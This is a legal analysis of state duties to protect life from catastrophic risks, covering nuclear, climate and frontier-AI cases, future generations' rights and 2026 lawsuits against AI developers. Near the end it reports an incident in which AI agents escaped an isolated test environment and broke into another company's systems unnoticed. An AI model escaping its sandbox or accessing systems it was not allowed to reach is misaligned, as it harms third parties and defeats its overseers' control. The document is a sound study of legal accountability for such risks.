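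Judge Pettiti, writing for seven of the dissenters, asked whether people had to be irradiated before they could go to court. He pointed out that the residents had only wanted a chance to prove the danger to a judge, and that the majority had required them to prove it before they could have that chance. He also quoted the residents' submission that the authorities had already given them iodine tablets in case of an accident, while people living further away would receive tablets only if one occurred. This difference in treatment is fairly good evidence that the danger was specific to the residents, though not that it was imminent.

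Neighbours of another Swiss plant, Beznau II, brought a similar case with a new report in which experts said the plant's safety systems were seriously flawed by modern standards. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland* (2000) ended in the same way. The judges relied on favourable assessments by Swiss safety bodies independent of the operator, and noted that international inspections had supported them. They added that each state should decide how to regulate nuclear power through its democratic processes.

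Both judgments concerned access to a court, so neither decided whether Switzerland had done enough to protect life. Still, governments can cite the requirement of imminent danger whenever an applicant complains about a possible accident. People in French Polynesia had met a similar obstacle in 1995. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened cases for the European Court of Human Rights, rejected their complaint about French nuclear tests because it did not regard them as victims.

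The Italian applicants also had support from their own state's experts, since parliamentary commissions had documented the danger in Campania. At Beznau in Switzerland, official inspectors considered the plant safe, and the residents relied on a German research institute whose independence the Swiss government disputed. An applicant will usually do better with a warning from the respondent government's own advisers than with a more alarming one from outside.

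### Kalkar: the risk that citizens must bear

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered the risk of unlikely but terrible accidents in 1978, in a case about a fast-breeder reactor under construction at Kalkar on the lower Rhine. This type of reactor is designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it consumes. A local farmer had challenged the reactor's licence, and an administrative court then asked the constitutional court whether the Atomic Energy Act could permit such a reactor, given that nobody could foresee all its consequences.

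The judges upheld the Act. The German constitution obliges the state to protect life and health, and the judges said even a remote chance of harm as grave as that from a reactor accident can trigger this duty. The Act met the duty by allowing a licence only if the operator took the precautions that current science and technology required. If scientists considered a precaution necessary but engineers could not yet build it, the authorities had to refuse the licence.

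The constitution did not, however, require absolute safety. The judges reasoned that almost no technology could be licensed if every conceivable danger had to be ruled out. When an accident is practically impossible according to the best available knowledge, everyone has to bear the remaining risk as part of living in society. Parliament and the government, not the courts, have the main responsibility for deciding whether to accept a technology under such uncertainty. But parliament may have to reconsider its decision if new developments undermine the assumptions behind it.

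Kalkar is often cited as a reason for courts to leave technology alone, and the result supports that. But the reasoning gives less support to a government that has no safety regime. Residual risk is what remains after the operator has taken every scientifically required precaution, and the German Act had a licensing system to check this. A state that lets companies decide how much testing is enough cannot easily call the remaining danger residual. The Kalkar reactor never operated, and its backers abandoned it in 1991 after years of political opposition and rising costs.

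### KlimaSeniorinnen: a duty to act on a global danger

The European court's 2024 climate judgment is the closest it has come to a ruling on a catastrophic risk. The applicants were four women and Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz, an association of more than 2,000 older women in Switzerland whose average age was 73. They argued that the government's weak climate policy exposed them to increasingly dangerous heatwaves. Swiss authorities refused to consider their demands for stronger measures, and the courts dismissed their appeals without examining whether the policy was adequate. The country's highest court thought there was still time to prevent dangerous warming.

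In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held that Article 8 gives people a right to effective protection by the state from the serious adverse effects of climate change on their lives, health and well-being. The court found by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated this right, and unanimously that it had denied the association access to a court, according to the court's *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures* (2024). The court did not decide whether the right to life also applied, although it drew on the principles developed under that right.

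#### Who could complain

The four women lost. The court does not allow a member of the public to challenge a policy simply because it is bad for everyone, and almost anyone could claim to be at risk from climate change. The judges therefore set an especially high threshold for individuals. Applicants must be highly exposed to the effects of climate change and have a pressing need for individual protection because measures to reduce the harm are absent or inadequate. Three of the women had described medical problems during heatwaves, but the judges thought reasonable precautions could relieve these problems. The fourth had asthma but had never consulted a doctor about the effects of heat.

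The association could bring the case without showing that any of its members met this threshold. To do so, an association must be lawfully established, or have standing to act, in the country concerned. It must also be dedicated to defending the human rights of its members or other affected people there, and genuinely qualified to represent them. The judges allowed associations to sue in this way because climate cases are costly and complex, and because the people who will suffer most from warming need a voice but have little influence over current policy. The ruling concerned duties to people now alive, and claims on behalf of people not yet born raise further difficulties.

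#### What Switzerland had to do

The European Court of Human Rights gave states less discretion over the goal of climate policy than over the means of achieving it. A state has to aim for carbon neutrality, in principle within about three decades, but it can largely choose between taxes, bans, subsidies and other policies. The court checks whether it has:

- set a timetable for carbon neutrality and quantified its remaining emissions, through a carbon budget or an equivalent method;
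- set intermediate targets;
- shown whether it is meeting them;
- kept the targets up to date with the best available evidence;
- acted in good time and consistently.

A state that fails one of these requirements is not automatically in breach, because the judges make an overall assessment. States must also publish the relevant information and have a procedure for taking the public's views into account.

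Switzerland failed on several points. Its law required a 20 per cent cut in emissions between 1990 and 2020, although the government's own assessment in 2009 had found that industrialised countries needed to cut theirs by 25 to 40 per cent. The average reduction between 2013 and 2020 was only about 11 per cent. Voters rejected a stronger law in 2021, and the country had no binding targets for 2025 to 2030 when the judges adopted their decision. It also had not calculated how much it could still emit. The association estimated that, under the government's plans, Switzerland would use up an equal per-person share of the remaining global carbon budget by around 2034.

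The judges left Switzerland to choose its own policies and did not specify the size of its carbon budget. The Committee of Ministers, a body of government representatives, supervises compliance with the court's judgments, including this one.

This reasoning depends heavily on agreement among scientists and governments. The judges relied on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose findings neither Switzerland nor the other governments in the case disputed. They could also cite the Paris Agreement and Switzerland's own promises. Judge Eicke, the only dissenter, still thought the other judges had gone beyond legitimate interpretation of the Convention.

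### A complaint about frontier AI

Suppose a member state of the Council of Europe hosts a company developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The state has no binding rules on testing, security or incident reporting for these models. A residents' association asks the government to introduce such rules, loses in the national courts, and complains to the European Court of Human Rights that the state has failed to protect the lives of the association's members.

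#### Did the state know of the risk?

The association has a good argument here. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Switzerland, acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Some governments also test advanced models themselves. If a government's own experts have warned of a danger, the association can compare the case to Campania, where much of the evidence came from official inquiries.

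However, a government can know that experts worry about something without knowing that it is a real risk to life. The first International AI Safety Report, which about 30 countries supported, found that experts disagreed widely about how likely humans are to lose control of AI. A government could not plausibly deny having heard the warnings, but it could say that it had considered them and found them speculative.

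#### Is the risk serious and immediate enough?

The difficulty is showing a real and imminent risk, since no court would dispute that a catastrophe is serious. In the climate case, the European Court of Human Rights interpreted "real and imminent" to mean a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat, with some closeness in place and time. It relaxed the usual understanding of imminence because the effects of climate change were already happening and might become irreversible. An AI catastrophe might also be irreversible, but its effects could not be observed in the same way until it had begun.

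A test centred on individuals can miss a large collective danger. Suppose a country of 60 million people faces a 1 per cent chance, over ten years, of an AI disaster that would kill 1 per cent of its population. Each resident's risk of dying in the disaster is 1 in 10,000 over the decade, which may not look like an imminent threat to any one person. Yet the expected number of deaths is 6,000 (0.01 × 0.01 × 60 million), and the disaster would kill 600,000 people at once if it happened. The Kalkar judges allowed for such cases by accepting that the required probability falls as the possible harm grows, but the European court has no equally clear rule.

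The association would do better to complain about a more familiar danger, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals. These could kill people in a way that courts already understand, and incidents that prove this may already have occurred. But the judges could then decide the case without addressing human extinction.

#### Could the state have done something reasonable?

AI is in one respect an easier subject for a court than climate change, because only a small number of companies develop frontier models, whereas greenhouse gases come from transport, farming, housing and almost every other part of the economy. In the court's older cases on dangerous industries, judges could likewise identify the source of the danger and the measures to apply to it. A government could require AI developers to test models for dangerous capabilities, protect them against theft, report serious incidents and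 allow inspections.

The requirements in *KlimaSeniorinnen* suggest what judges might look for, but the analogy breaks down at the most important point.

| Requirement for climate policy | Nearest equivalent for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| A timetable for carbon neutrality and a quantified limit on emissions | A maximum acceptable level of risk, for which there is no agreed unit or figure |
| Intermediate targets | Levels of capability at which a developer must add safeguards |
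| Evidence that the state is meeting its targets | Independent tests, audits and incident reports |
| Targets updated with the best evidence | Regular revision of the safeguards as models improve |
| Timely and consistent action | Rules in force before companies release the models they cover |

Without an equivalent of carbon neutrality for AI, the judges would have no accepted goal for measuring the government's efforts. The Council of Europe's own AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, requires its parties to identify, assess and reduce risks to human rights, but it does not set an acceptable level of risk.

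#### How much discretion does the state have?

A government with no rules would be in the weakest position, because the court could find that the government had failed to regulate a dangerous activity and would not have to choose between particular regulations. A member of the European Union would be better placed, because since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The association would then have to show that these rules were clearly inadequate or that nobody enforced them. Judges would probably defer to the government on both points unless the failure was obvious.

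The complaint is strongest as a demand that the government investigate the danger, tell the public what it finds and adopt some system of supervision. Courts can review whether the government has done these things without predicting the future of AI. A request to ban a model or halt AI research is far weaker, because judges would have to choose the policy as well as require the government to have one.

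#### Would the court hear the case?

Standing may be the hardest part of a lawsuit over AI catastrophe. An individual would struggle to show that the risk threatened them more than anyone else, and an association could not simply rely on *KlimaSeniorinnen*, which allowed associations to sue on behalf of their members over climate change. In the Campania case, which concerned pollution, the European Court of Human Rights refused to let environmental associations do the same because it had created that rule for climate change alone. An association suing over AI could reply that AI, like climate change, poses a global danger that affects everyone and that few individuals could afford to litigate. That is a reasonable argument for extending the rule, but the court refused to extend it to pollution, where the evidence of harm was much stronger.

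### Should human rights settle technology policy?

Some lawyers think judges should not accept such a complaint even if the risk is real. Stefan Trechsel, a member of the former European Commission of Human Rights, argued this in his dissent in the Mühleberg nuclear case (available on the legal database Lexploria). He imagined a state taking military action that put people in certain areas in serious danger, and could not believe those people were entitled to have a court decide whether the action was lawful. He thought energy policy likewise affected the whole country and belonged to its democratic institutions. The Swiss government added that political debate would become meaningless if courts had the last word on every such decision.

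The right to life can also weigh against caution. AI might help doctors detect cancer or researchers develop medicines, so delaying it could lead to deaths. Patients who would benefit from a new system have the same right to life as people who fear it, and a court hearing one side's complaint is poorly placed to compare the two groups. Opponents of a data centre or chip factory could also use a broad right to safety to delay it for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe.

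The dissenters in the Mühleberg case accepted that a country's decision to use nuclear power was political, but they distinguished it from the question of whether a particular plant met the legal conditions for its licence. A court could review the licence without taking over the political decision. This distinction works well where parliament has already set safety standards, but it helps less where the complaint is that parliament has set none.

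Another reason for judicial review, which the European Court of Human Rights gave in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, is that elected governments may sacrifice long-term safety to short-term interests. But the court also said that democratic institutions, supervised by the courts, should still weigh the immediate conflicts over policy, even if climate change threatened humanity's existence in the longer term. The objection that these decisions belong to elected bodies is therefore persuasive against judges who set an acceptable level of AI risk themselves. It is much less persuasive against an order to assess the danger and publish the results, because that would give voters and legislators more information for their own decision.

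### Why the duty barely exists in the United States

The US Constitution generally protects people from the government, but does not oblige the government to protect them from each other. The leading case is *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989). Social workers in Wisconsin had received repeated reports that Joshua DeShaney was being abused, but left him with his father. When Joshua was four, his father beat him so severely that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the county had not violated Joshua's constitutional rights, because his father, not the county, had committed the violence.

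On the facts, Joshua's claim was much stronger than any claim about AI. The authorities knew who was in danger, who was responsible and how to intervene. If the Constitution did not require them to protect Joshua, it is hard to see how it could require the federal government to protect the whole population from an AI company.

The exceptions are narrow. A state must look after people it holds in custody, such as prisoners. Many federal appeals courts also recognise a claim where officials created the danger or made it worse. Someone suing over AI might argue that the government had done this by funding a dangerous system. But courts usually require both an affirmative act that endangered the claimant in particular and extremely serious fault by the officials. A general failure to regulate would not qualify.

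The United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but the Senate declared that its main provisions were not self-executing, so people cannot rely on them directly in American courts. Congress could pass a statute requiring the government to regulate AI. Until it does, the human-rights argument is weakest in the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based.

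### People in other countries

The European Convention's territorial limits also restrict the duty to protect. Verfassungsblog's *The Meaning of Carbon Budget within a Wide Margin of Appreciation* (2024) notes that the European court rejected two other climate cases as inadmissible on the same day as the Swiss judgment. In one, *Duarte Agostinho*, six young people from Portugal sued their own country and 32 others, arguing that every state whose emissions harmed them owed them protection. The judges refused to extend jurisdiction that far because states would then owe duties to people almost anywhere in the world. The claim against Portugal also failed, because the applicants had not first gone to the Portuguese courts.

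Some other bodies take a broader approach. In 2021 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child accepted that a state could owe duties to children abroad if it controlled the source of emissions that foreseeably harmed them. That reasoning could apply to an AI developer with users around the world, because its home government can control what the developer does. The Committee still rejected the complaint, because the children who brought it had not tried the national courts first.

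German constitutional law falls between these two. In July 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a complaint by two Yemeni men whose relatives had died in an American drone strike in 2012. The United States used its air base at Ramstein, in western Germany, to relay data for drone operations. The men argued that Germany had to do more to ensure these operations complied with international law.

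The judges accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad from another state's actions. The duty arises only if there is a sufficient connection to the German state and a serious danger of systematic violations of the international law that protects life. The Yemeni men lost because the judges did not find such a danger and gave the German government considerable latitude in assessing whether its ally was acting lawfully.

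A claimant could try to apply the Ramstein test to a foreign army that ran its targeting software in a German data centre. The data centre might provide the connection to Germany, and evidence of repeated unlawful strikes might show a systematic violation of international law. The test is a poor fit for an accident with a commercial AI model, because a company can cause a disaster abroad without any state systematically breaking international law.

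## Can claims be brought for future generations?

In an intergenerational claim, plaintiffs argue that present conduct wrongs young people or people not yet born. Courts have accepted some of these claims, usually because living people already had a stake or because a constitution or statute required the government to protect future generations. Few judges have recognized people not yet born as having rights of their own, and the European Court of Human Rights confirmed in *KlimaSeniorinnen* that Convention rights belong only to living people.

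Lawyers use the phrase "rights of future generations" for three different kinds of case:

- living children sue over what present policy will do to them later in their lives;
- a living person sues on behalf of people who do not yet exist;
- a court enforces a government's duty to protect the future, without deciding whether the unborn have rights.

### Living children and their own future

In December 2019 Germany passed a law requiring a cut in greenhouse gas emissions of at least 55 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. It set yearly limits up to 2030 and left the government to decide in 2025 on limits for the years after that. The people who challenged the law included German children, residents of the German coast and islands, and fifteen people in Bangladesh and Nepal. The case is known as *Neubauer v. Germany*, after the young activist Luisa Neubauer.

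The judges rejected the complainants' main argument, that the state had failed to protect their lives, health and property. They accepted that the duty to protect life covers climate change, but gave parliament wide discretion over how to fulfil it. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), a strategy that did not aim for climate neutrality would have been plainly unsuitable. Germany, however, was aiming for neutrality by 2050.

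The complainants won on freedom instead, by an argument with four steps:

1. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere, so any limit on warming leaves a fixed amount that each country can still emit.
2. The German constitution obliges the state to respect such a limit. Parliament had chosen the Paris Agreement's target of well below 2°C and preferably 1.5°C.
3. Under the 2019 law, Germany would use up most of its remaining share by 2030, according to estimates by the government's expert advisers.
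4. The state would then have to restrict emissions drastically, and because almost every activity causes emissions, this could curtail almost every freedom.

The judges concluded that the law already threatened the complainants' future freedom and did too little to spread the burden over time. They gave parliament until the end of 2022 to specify how emissions would fall after 2030, but did not order a larger cut before 2030.

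In its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a generous approach to standing. The judges reasoned that the young German complainants could sue immediately because a later lawsuit might come too late to undo the damage. They could do so even though the restrictions would affect practically everyone in Germany. The complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal failed on this point because German restrictions would never apply to them. The judges also stressed that the young Germans were relying on their own rights and "not asserting the rights of unborn persons or even of entire future generations".

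*Neubauer* is a weaker precedent for catastrophic risk than it first appears. The judges accepted the complainants' claim of harm from future legal restrictions, which followed almost arithmetically from the emissions the law allowed, but rejected their claim about the physical danger to their lives.

### Speaking for people not yet born

The best-known case brought on behalf of future generations is *Oposa v. Factoran*, which the Supreme Court of the Philippines decided in July 1993. A group of children sued through their parents to make the environment secretary, Fulgencio Factoran, cancel every timber licence in the country. They said that the Philippines had about 16 million hectares of rainforest 25 years before the suit and that only 1.2 million remained in 1987. A trial judge had dismissed the case, partly because he considered logging policy a political question.

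The Philippine Supreme Court reinstated the children's lawsuit. The constitution gave Filipinos a right to a balanced and healthful ecology, and the judges held that the children could sue for themselves, others of their generation and future generations. The children had described the forests as property the state held in trust for them and their descendants. Koistinen (2025) notes in *Litigating for the Future* that the court adopted similar language.

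Lawyers have since questioned how much the ruling achieved, and the Philippine legal scholar Dante Gatmaytan has called it a Pyrrhic victory. The children were alive and had a constitutional right themselves, so the court could have let them sue without mentioning the unborn. The ruling also only allowed the case to continue. It cancelled no licences, and the children never won at trial.

The Philippine Supreme Court nevertheless kept the idea of suing for the unborn, and in 2010 it adopted procedural rules that let any Filipino bring an environmental case on their behalf. One of its judges, Marvic Leonen, objected in *Segovia v. Climate Change Commission* (2017), a failed attempt to have half of the country's road space reserved for walking and cycling. He argued that living people have no authority to decide what is best for people who will live in different circumstances, and that a judgment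 obtained in the name of future people could limit the arguments they can make for themselves. In his view, living claimants should sue to enforce their own rights.

South Korea's Constitutional Court held in a 2024 climate case that judges should review a law more strictly when it affects children and future generations, because neither can vote. This is a good argument for having courts check whether a government has considered the long term. It does not answer Leonen's objection, because a court still does not know how people without a vote would have voted.

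### Duties that do not depend on the rights of the unborn

Pennsylvania's constitution makes the state the trustee of public natural resources for all the people, "including generations yet to come", and a trustee has to treat present and future beneficiaries impartially. During the shale-gas boom, the state leased forest land to drilling companies and moved hundreds of millions of dollars of the proceeds into its general budget. The Pennsylvania Environmental Defense Foundation sued, and in 2017 the state's Supreme Court ruled that gas royalties were part of the trust and that the legislature could not spend them on unrelated purposes.

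The judges only had to examine what the trustee had done with the property, so they did not need to know who the future Pennsylvanians would be or what each of them wanted. The foundation still needed standing, which it had through its living members.

This case relied on the public trust doctrine, an old principle that the state holds certain resources, originally navigable waters, for the public. American climate campaigners have tried to extend it to the atmosphere, mostly without success. Some judges have objected that the doctrine stops the state from giving away or damaging what it holds, but does not compel it to regulate everyone else. That distinction would matter in an AI case, where the usual complaint is that the government has failed to regulate private companies.

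A statute can also create a duty to future generations. Planning law in New South Wales requires officials to consider fairness between generations. When a state commission refused permission for the Bylong coal mine, one reason was that the present generation would receive the economic benefits while later ones would suffer environmental and other harms. The mining company challenged the refusal and lost. Nobody had to represent future generations in that case, because the law already required officials to consider their interests.

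Article 20a of the German constitution requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life, partly for future generations. Judges can enforce it, but nobody can bring a constitutional complaint based on it alone. Two environmental associations tried in *Neubauer*, calling themselves "advocates of nature", and the judges rejected their complaints as inadmissible.

### The end of *Juliana*

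*Juliana v. United States* combined all three approaches. Twenty-one young Americans sued the federal government in Oregon in August 2015, together with an environmental organisation and the climate scientist James Hansen, who appeared as guardian for future generations. They argued that by promoting fossil fuels, the government had violated their constitutional rights and its duties under the public trust doctrine. They asked the court to order a national plan for reducing emissions.

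Judge Ann Aiken let the case proceed in 2016, but a federal appeals court stopped it in January 2020 by two votes to one. The majority accepted that some of the claimants had suffered real injuries and had enough evidence of causation to continue. It dismissed the case for lack of redressability, meaning that a court had no power to grant the remedy they sought. A judge would have had to supervise energy policy for many years, which the majority considered a task for Congress and the president.

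The claimants then narrowed their request to a declaration that the government was violating their rights. Aiken accepted the change in 2023, but in May 2024 the appeals court ordered her to dismiss the case. The Supreme Court declined to hear it in March 2025. The case ended after almost ten years without a trial or a final ruling on whether a federal public trust covers the atmosphere.

Judge Josephine Staton's 2020 dissent is the part of *Juliana* most relevant to catastrophic risk. She argued that the Constitution does not allow the government to bring about the nation's destruction, and called this the perpetuity principle. The principle would apply more directly to nuclear war than to most environmental harm, but it remains the view of one dissenting judge.

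### International opinions and principles

International lawyers discuss these questions under the heading of intergenerational equity. *Intergenerational Equity* (Wewerinke-Singh and Mead, 2025) describes it as a responsibility to ensure that future generations inherit a habitable planet. Two international courts considered it in advisory opinions published in July 2025.

The ICJ's opinion on climate change treated intergenerational equity as a guide to interpreting states' existing obligations. Governments should consider the interests of future generations when deciding how to meet those obligations. The court did not treat the principle as a separate right under which future generations, or someone acting for them, could sue.

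The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in its opinion OC-32. It recognised a right to a healthy climate and said this right protects the collective interests of present and future generations. A divided court also held that international law absolutely prohibits conduct that could irreversibly damage the ecological balance on which life depends. A large nuclear war seems to fit that description, although the judges were writing about the climate and the environment. No nuclear-armed state accepts the court's jurisdiction.

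The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, which a group of experts adopted in February 2023, make the boldest claims. They attribute human rights to future generations, defined as those that do not yet exist but will. The Principles are not a treaty and bind nobody. The experts said they were clarifying existing law, but the UN's special rapporteur on climate change thought the Principles might be more prescriptive than that. The case law supports the rapporteur's doubt, since most courts have not accepted that future generations have enforceable rights.

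### What courts do with these arguments

The most systematic evidence comes from Koistinen, a researcher at the University of Eastern Finland. She searched the climate-litigation databases of Columbia University's Sabin Center for terms such as "future generations" and "intergenerational", and added cases from the academic literature. She kept cases that had produced a judicial decision by 31 March 2025 and in which the claimants or the court had referred to future generations. That left 83 cases from 24 countries, the European Court of Human Rights and two UN committees. More than a third were American.

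| What Koistinen found | Cases out of 83 |
|---|---|
| Someone relied on the right to a healthy environment | 49 |
| Claimants invoked rights of future generations | 30 |
| Someone relied on the public trust doctrine | 26 |
| The court itself used the language of rights for future generations | 21 |
| Claimants mentioned future generations and the judgment did not | 18 |
| The court mentioned them only when summarising the claimants' case | 14 |

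In 32 of the 83 cases, the judges did not seriously consider the argument. Courts in countries such as Brazil, Colombia, India, Nepal and South Africa were more receptive than most in Europe and North America. Australia was an exception, probably because its planning laws mention the subject.

These figures describe what lawyers and judges wrote, not whether the argument affected the outcome. A court might mention future generations in a case it would have decided the same way anyway. The sample is also a small part of climate litigation. There were 3,099 climate cases by the end of June 2025, according to PreventionWeb's *Global climate litigation report* (2025).

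Koistinen suggests that judges may hesitate partly because hardly anyone defines "future generations". Nolan's central criticism in *Children and Future Generations Rights before the Courts* (2024) is also that the term goes undefined. For example, when Colombia's Supreme Court ruled in 2018 on a claim by young people against deforestation in the Amazon, it called the claimants a future generation without explaining why, although they had argued the point at length. An Ontario court was more careful. It treated future generations as people who do not yet exist, and then asked separately whether young claimants could represent them.

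Nolan argues that confusing today's children with future generations can hurt both groups. Money that a government spends on the distant future is not available to reduce child poverty now, and a court cannot weigh the two interests if it treats them as one. Judges might also stretch children's rights to cover people born a century later, and lose sight of harm that children are already suffering. She wants each court to say whom it means, but does not propose a universal definition.

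Pinto e Netto, in *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations' "Rights"* (2026), would drop the language of rights altogether. She argues that these rights are too vague for a judge to identify who holds them or what they require, and that constitutions already impose duties on the state that do not depend on such rights. The Pennsylvania and New South Wales cases are good evidence for her view, because the judges in both enforced concrete rules about the future without attributing rights to anyone unborn.

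### Nuclear weapons and AI

The ICJ referred to later generations several times in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. It said that the environment represents the health of human beings, "including generations unborn", and warned that radiation could cause genetic defects and illness in people born later. It said it had to consider this harm, along with other characteristics of nuclear weapons, when applying the law on the use of force and the law of armed conflict. But it did not base any of its six conclusions on the rights of future people.

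Judge Weeramantry had wanted to go further in 1995, when New Zealand tried to reopen its case against France. In his dissent, he argued that the ICJ should see itself as a trustee for the unborn, as a national court is for an infant. The Human Rights Committee had avoided the question of who can speak for the unborn in *E.H.P. v. Canada* (1982). A resident of Port Hope, Ontario, had complained about radioactive waste on behalf of the town's present and future generations. The Committee treated the mention of future generations as an expression of concern and rejected the complaint because she had not first used the Canadian courts.

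No court appears to have decided a case about nuclear weapons or AI on the basis of future generations' rights. The public trust claim in *Hunt v. OpenAI* failed. The nearest success concerns nuclear waste, and it rested on a statute rather than on rights. In 2004 an American appeals court reviewed radiation limits that would apply for only 10,000 years at a planned repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada. Congress had told the regulator to follow the findings of the National Academy of Sciences, which had found no scientific reason for a 10,000-year cutoff, since the greatest exposure might come much later. The court struck down the cutoff, and the regulator eventually replaced it with one of a million years.

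*Neubauer* would be hard to apply to nuclear weapons. Each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted leaves less of a fixed budget for later years, whereas a year of successful nuclear deterrence uses up no such budget. Children still have a larger stake than older people, because they will live with the risk for longer. If the chance of nuclear war were, for illustration, 1 per cent a year, someone with 80 years left to live would have about a 55 per cent chance of experiencing one, and someone with ten years left would have about a 10 per cent chance. That gives children a reason to sue in their own names, but they would still have to prove the annual risk.

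The analogy with AI is somewhat closer. A company that publishes the weights of a dangerous model, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot recall every copy. A claimant could argue that weak rules now will force a government to impose surveillance or emergency bans later. In Germany, though, the claimant would have no numerical limit already adopted by parliament and no constitutional provision written for the problem, both of which the *Neubauer* complainants had. Article 20a obliges parliament to act on sufficiently reliable signs of serious or irreversible harm to the natural environment. That clearly covers nuclear fallout, but it would not cover most dangers from AI unless they also threatened the environment.

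Leonen's objection is also stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons. Hardly anyone thinks future generations would want a nuclear war, but they might be grateful for medicines that AI helped discover. A guardian who asked a court to halt AI development would be assuming that future generations would prefer the delay.

### Does a duty need an identifiable victim?

A deeper difficulty is the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. A major policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a century it will have changed who exists. Suppose a government chooses a reckless energy policy, and people in 2150 live poorer but still worthwhile lives because of it. Those particular people would never have been born under a safer policy, so it is hard to say that the reckless policy made any of them worse off.

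The problem arises as long as the policy is one of the causes of who is born, so some critics' reply that there are countless other influences does not remove it. A better answer for a court is that many legal duties do not require such a comparison. Drunk driving is an offence even if the driver hits nobody. A company that sells contaminated baby food with a long shelf life breaks its duty of care even if the child who will eat it has not yet been conceived. The Pennsylvania trustee had to preserve the trust's property for whoever would later be entitled to benefit from it.

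A claim for compensation is different because the claimant must show a loss. Courts have faced a version of the non-identity problem in "wrongful life" cases, where a disabled child argues that without a doctor's negligence they would not have been born. Most courts have rejected these claims, partly because they cannot compare a life with not existing. So the law can impose a duty before any victim exists, but a person who owes their existence to the breach may be unable to recover damages for it.

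Neither answer fully deals with extinction. Climate change will leave people who suffer from it and can sue. If humanity died out, there would be no later claimants, and everyone killed would have been alive at the time. A living child can already complain about the threat to their own life without representing the unborn, but that complaint leaves out the loss of all the generations that would have followed.

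Many people who worry about extinction care most about the people who would never be born. But the law generally gives nobody a right to be brought into existence, for good reasons that include protecting people's decisions about pregnancy. The Maastricht Principles disclaim any right to be born and cover only generations that will exist. A legal duty to keep humanity going would therefore have to be an obligation on governments, as in Staton's perpetuity principle, or come from a statute that set a long time horizon, as Congress did for Yucca Mountain.

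## On what grounds are AI companies sued over catastrophic risk?

The claimants who sued AI companies over catastrophic risk in 2026 relied mostly on state laws against misleading business practices, dangerous products and public nuisances. They made almost no arguments based on human rights or duties to future generations.

Claimants rely on consumer law mainly because human-rights treaties bind states, not companies, and American law barely recognises a claim that the government failed to regulate a developer. Consumer law applies to companies directly. It also lets an attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, sue without waiting for an injured customer, and lets a judge order the company to stop. But legislators wrote these laws to deal with false advertising and shoddy goods, so claimants have to present a threat to humanity as a kind of bad business practice.

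### Five actions in six months

Several of the cases refer to the same incident in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI has since called the attack a "warning shot" for the world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

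The incident was far from a catastrophe, but it gave claimants a recent example of the technology escaping its owner's control, which people suing over nuclear war have never had.

| Claimant, defendant and date | Court | Legal grounds | Main orders sought | Position in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida v. OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman (1 June) | State court, Highlands County, Florida | Deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, product liability, fraud, public nuisance | Penalties, damages and limits on ChatGPT; since 28 September, also an interim ban on new models without outside safeguards and approval | Interim motion pending |
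| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology v. OpenAI (29 September) | California Superior Court | Unfair Competition Law, including breaches of computer-access law | A ban on unauthorised access to computers and on unfair practices that threaten serious public harm | No reported ruling |
| Eight states v. OpenAI (October) | Courts in several states | Claims over harm to users, especially children, and deception | Penalties, and no self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values | No reported ruling |
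| Four nonprofits v. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI (12 November) | San Francisco Superior Court | Unfair Competition Law, including public nuisance | A freeze on developing the most advanced models | No ruling |
| California v. OpenAI (16 November) | San Francisco Superior Court | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance | Safer testing practices, surrender of profits, penalties | No ruling |

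The one significant decision so far was about where to hold a trial. OpenAI moved Florida's lawsuit to federal court in July, arguing that one of its ten counts depended on a federal law protecting children's privacy online. Florida called the move "preposterous" and accused the company of wanting to delay the case (Tom's Hardware, *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*). A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The ruling helped Florida, but it has no bearing on whether OpenAI broke the law.

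### How Florida's chatbot case became a case about new models

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) was mainly about ChatGPT's effects on its users. Attorney General James Uthmeier alleged that the chatbot had helped mass shooters, encouraged suicide and addicted teenagers, while OpenAI advertised it as safe. In the product-liability count, he argued that OpenAI and Altman had released ChatGPT despite believing that it could lead to human extinction, and that this danger outweighed any benefit to ordinary users.

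That argument is weak as it stands. A product-liability claim concerns the product that the company sold, and Altman's warnings were mostly about future systems far more capable than the chatbot Floridians were using in 2026.

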